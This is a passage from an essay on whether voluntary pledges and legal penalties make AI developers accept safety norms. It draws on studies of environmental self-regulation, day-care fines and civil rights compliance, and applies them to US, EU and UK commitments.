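| **Enforcement** | Deadlines, but no known penalty | No timetable or penalties announced | Unclear whether binding; no penalties announced |

OpenAI and Anthropic signed all three. They may care more about safety than the other companies, or they may have more to lose by staying away. If a company advertises a safeguard it doesn't have, the FTC can accuse it of deceiving consumers, which gives specific promises some legal weight in the United States. It would be much harder to bring a case over a promise to be prudent.

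The king's meetings come closest to the conditions for persuasion, since people argued over a text in private and met more than once. The king spoke of "robust debate" and a willingness to listen. But WSOC-TV's *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* cites Andrew Rogoyski of the Surrey Institute for People-Centred AI, who told the Associated Press that an invitation to Buckingham Palace has a certain cachet. Johnston called this social influence. An executive who enjoys the king's approval in December may still allow a rushed release in January, when the king isn't there.

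### When companies keep their promises

In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel tested whether legal pressure helps a voluntary promise take effect. Their study covered 1993 to 2003 and followed American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act. The Environmental Protection Agency reduced penalties for companies that found their own violations, reported them and committed to policing themselves. Short and Toffel examined which facilities improved their compliance after making this commitment.

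Short and Toffel found that facilities were more likely to follow through on commitments to self-regulate when regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and when they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of punishment. Facilities with a poor compliance record were significantly less likely to do so. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can draw on a company's own sense of obligation but can't replace enforcement.

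Close inspection and direct threats may thus have different effects, although both come from the regulator. Inspection makes it harder for a company to neglect its promise and reassures it that its rivals can't neglect theirs. A company that promises under threat may only want the threat to go away. But the facilities that volunteered unprompted may have been the ones that already cared, in which case the threat didn't weaken anyone's motives. The study measured conduct, so it also can't show whether managers changed how they thought about pollution.

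The design of the White House accord is unpromising by this standard, because the companies signed under heavy political pressure and no agency regularly inspects what they do. The EU is better placed, because its AI Office can demand documents and evaluate models. Australia's proposed protection for companies that report their own incidents resembles the American environmental programme, and Short and Toffel's results suggest that it would work best alongside frequent checks.

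### Fines that become prices

Gneezy and Rustichini's day-care experiment is the best-known evidence that a penalty can weaken a norm. It ran for twenty weeks in Haifa in 1998. From the fifth week, some centres fined parents 10 shekels, less than $3, for arriving more than ten minutes late, and late collections there roughly doubled. Those centres dropped the fine after the sixteenth week, but their parents were still late just as often when the study ended four weeks later.

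Parents may have begun to treat lateness as something they could buy, but Gneezy and Rustichini also considered whether parents had learned from the fine how little would happen to them. Before the fine, a parent might have worried that the centre would exclude her child. Afterwards she knew that the worst outcome was a charge of 10 shekels, and she still knew this once the fine was abolished.

Both explanations could apply to an AI developer. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is 0.005 per cent of revenue. An executive who had treated a safety test as an obligation might start to see skipping it as a small expense. The EU's maximum fine of 3 per cent of revenue would cost the same company $600 million, which is harder to regard as a fee.

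The experiment is a limited guide to firms, though. It covered ten centres and only four weeks without the fine. Parents knew the teacher who had to stay late, whereas developers don't know most of the people an unsafe model might harm. Companies also routinely calculate costs, so they may have less goodwill for a fine to destroy. Individual engineers are probably more at risk of losing it. An engineer who used to raise problems because they worried her may stop once her company has a compliance department, because she assumes that anything legal is now someone else's responsibility. Baum's advice to consider developers' own motives when designing a constraint applies here too.

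Lauren Edelman's *Working Law* (2016) describes how American civil rights law gradually lost substance. Employers responded to the law by creating policies, training and complaint procedures, and judges increasingly treated these as evidence of compliance, sometimes without asking whether they worked. If AI developers help write a safety standard and judges then treat following it as proof of care, the industry's existing habits could become the legal definition of safety.

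### How law can help acceptance and hide it

Law can still help people accept a norm. If the law requires another month of testing, a safety manager who wants that month no longer has to persuade her chief executive that the delay is worth losing customers, because competitors must take the month too. She can hire staff, some of whom may come to believe in the work. Engineers also see from the law that people outside their industry take the danger seriously. And a legal requirement can keep a practice going during years when only a few employees care about it.

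It also makes those employees much harder to find, because a company that believes in testing and one that despises it will both run a test if the penalty for skipping it is large enough. Differences should appear where the duty stops, so a researcher could check whether a developer that signed the EU's code protects users elsewhere just as carefully. That test is imperfect, because training and filtering one model for the whole world may cost less than maintaining a special version for Europe. Better evidence may come from companies that sell high-risk systems, which now have until at least December 2027 to meet rules that most of them had expected to face in August 2026. Some will have kept the safeguards they had already built, and others may have switched them off or moved the engineers to other projects.

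The same amendments weakened a duty that had already taken effect. Since February 2025, the European Union had required companies to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff. It now requires them only to take measures to support AI literacy. Training is cheap and good for business, so continuing it is weak evidence that a company has accepted the norm. A company that cancelled its courses as soon as the wording changed, however, had probably never accepted it.
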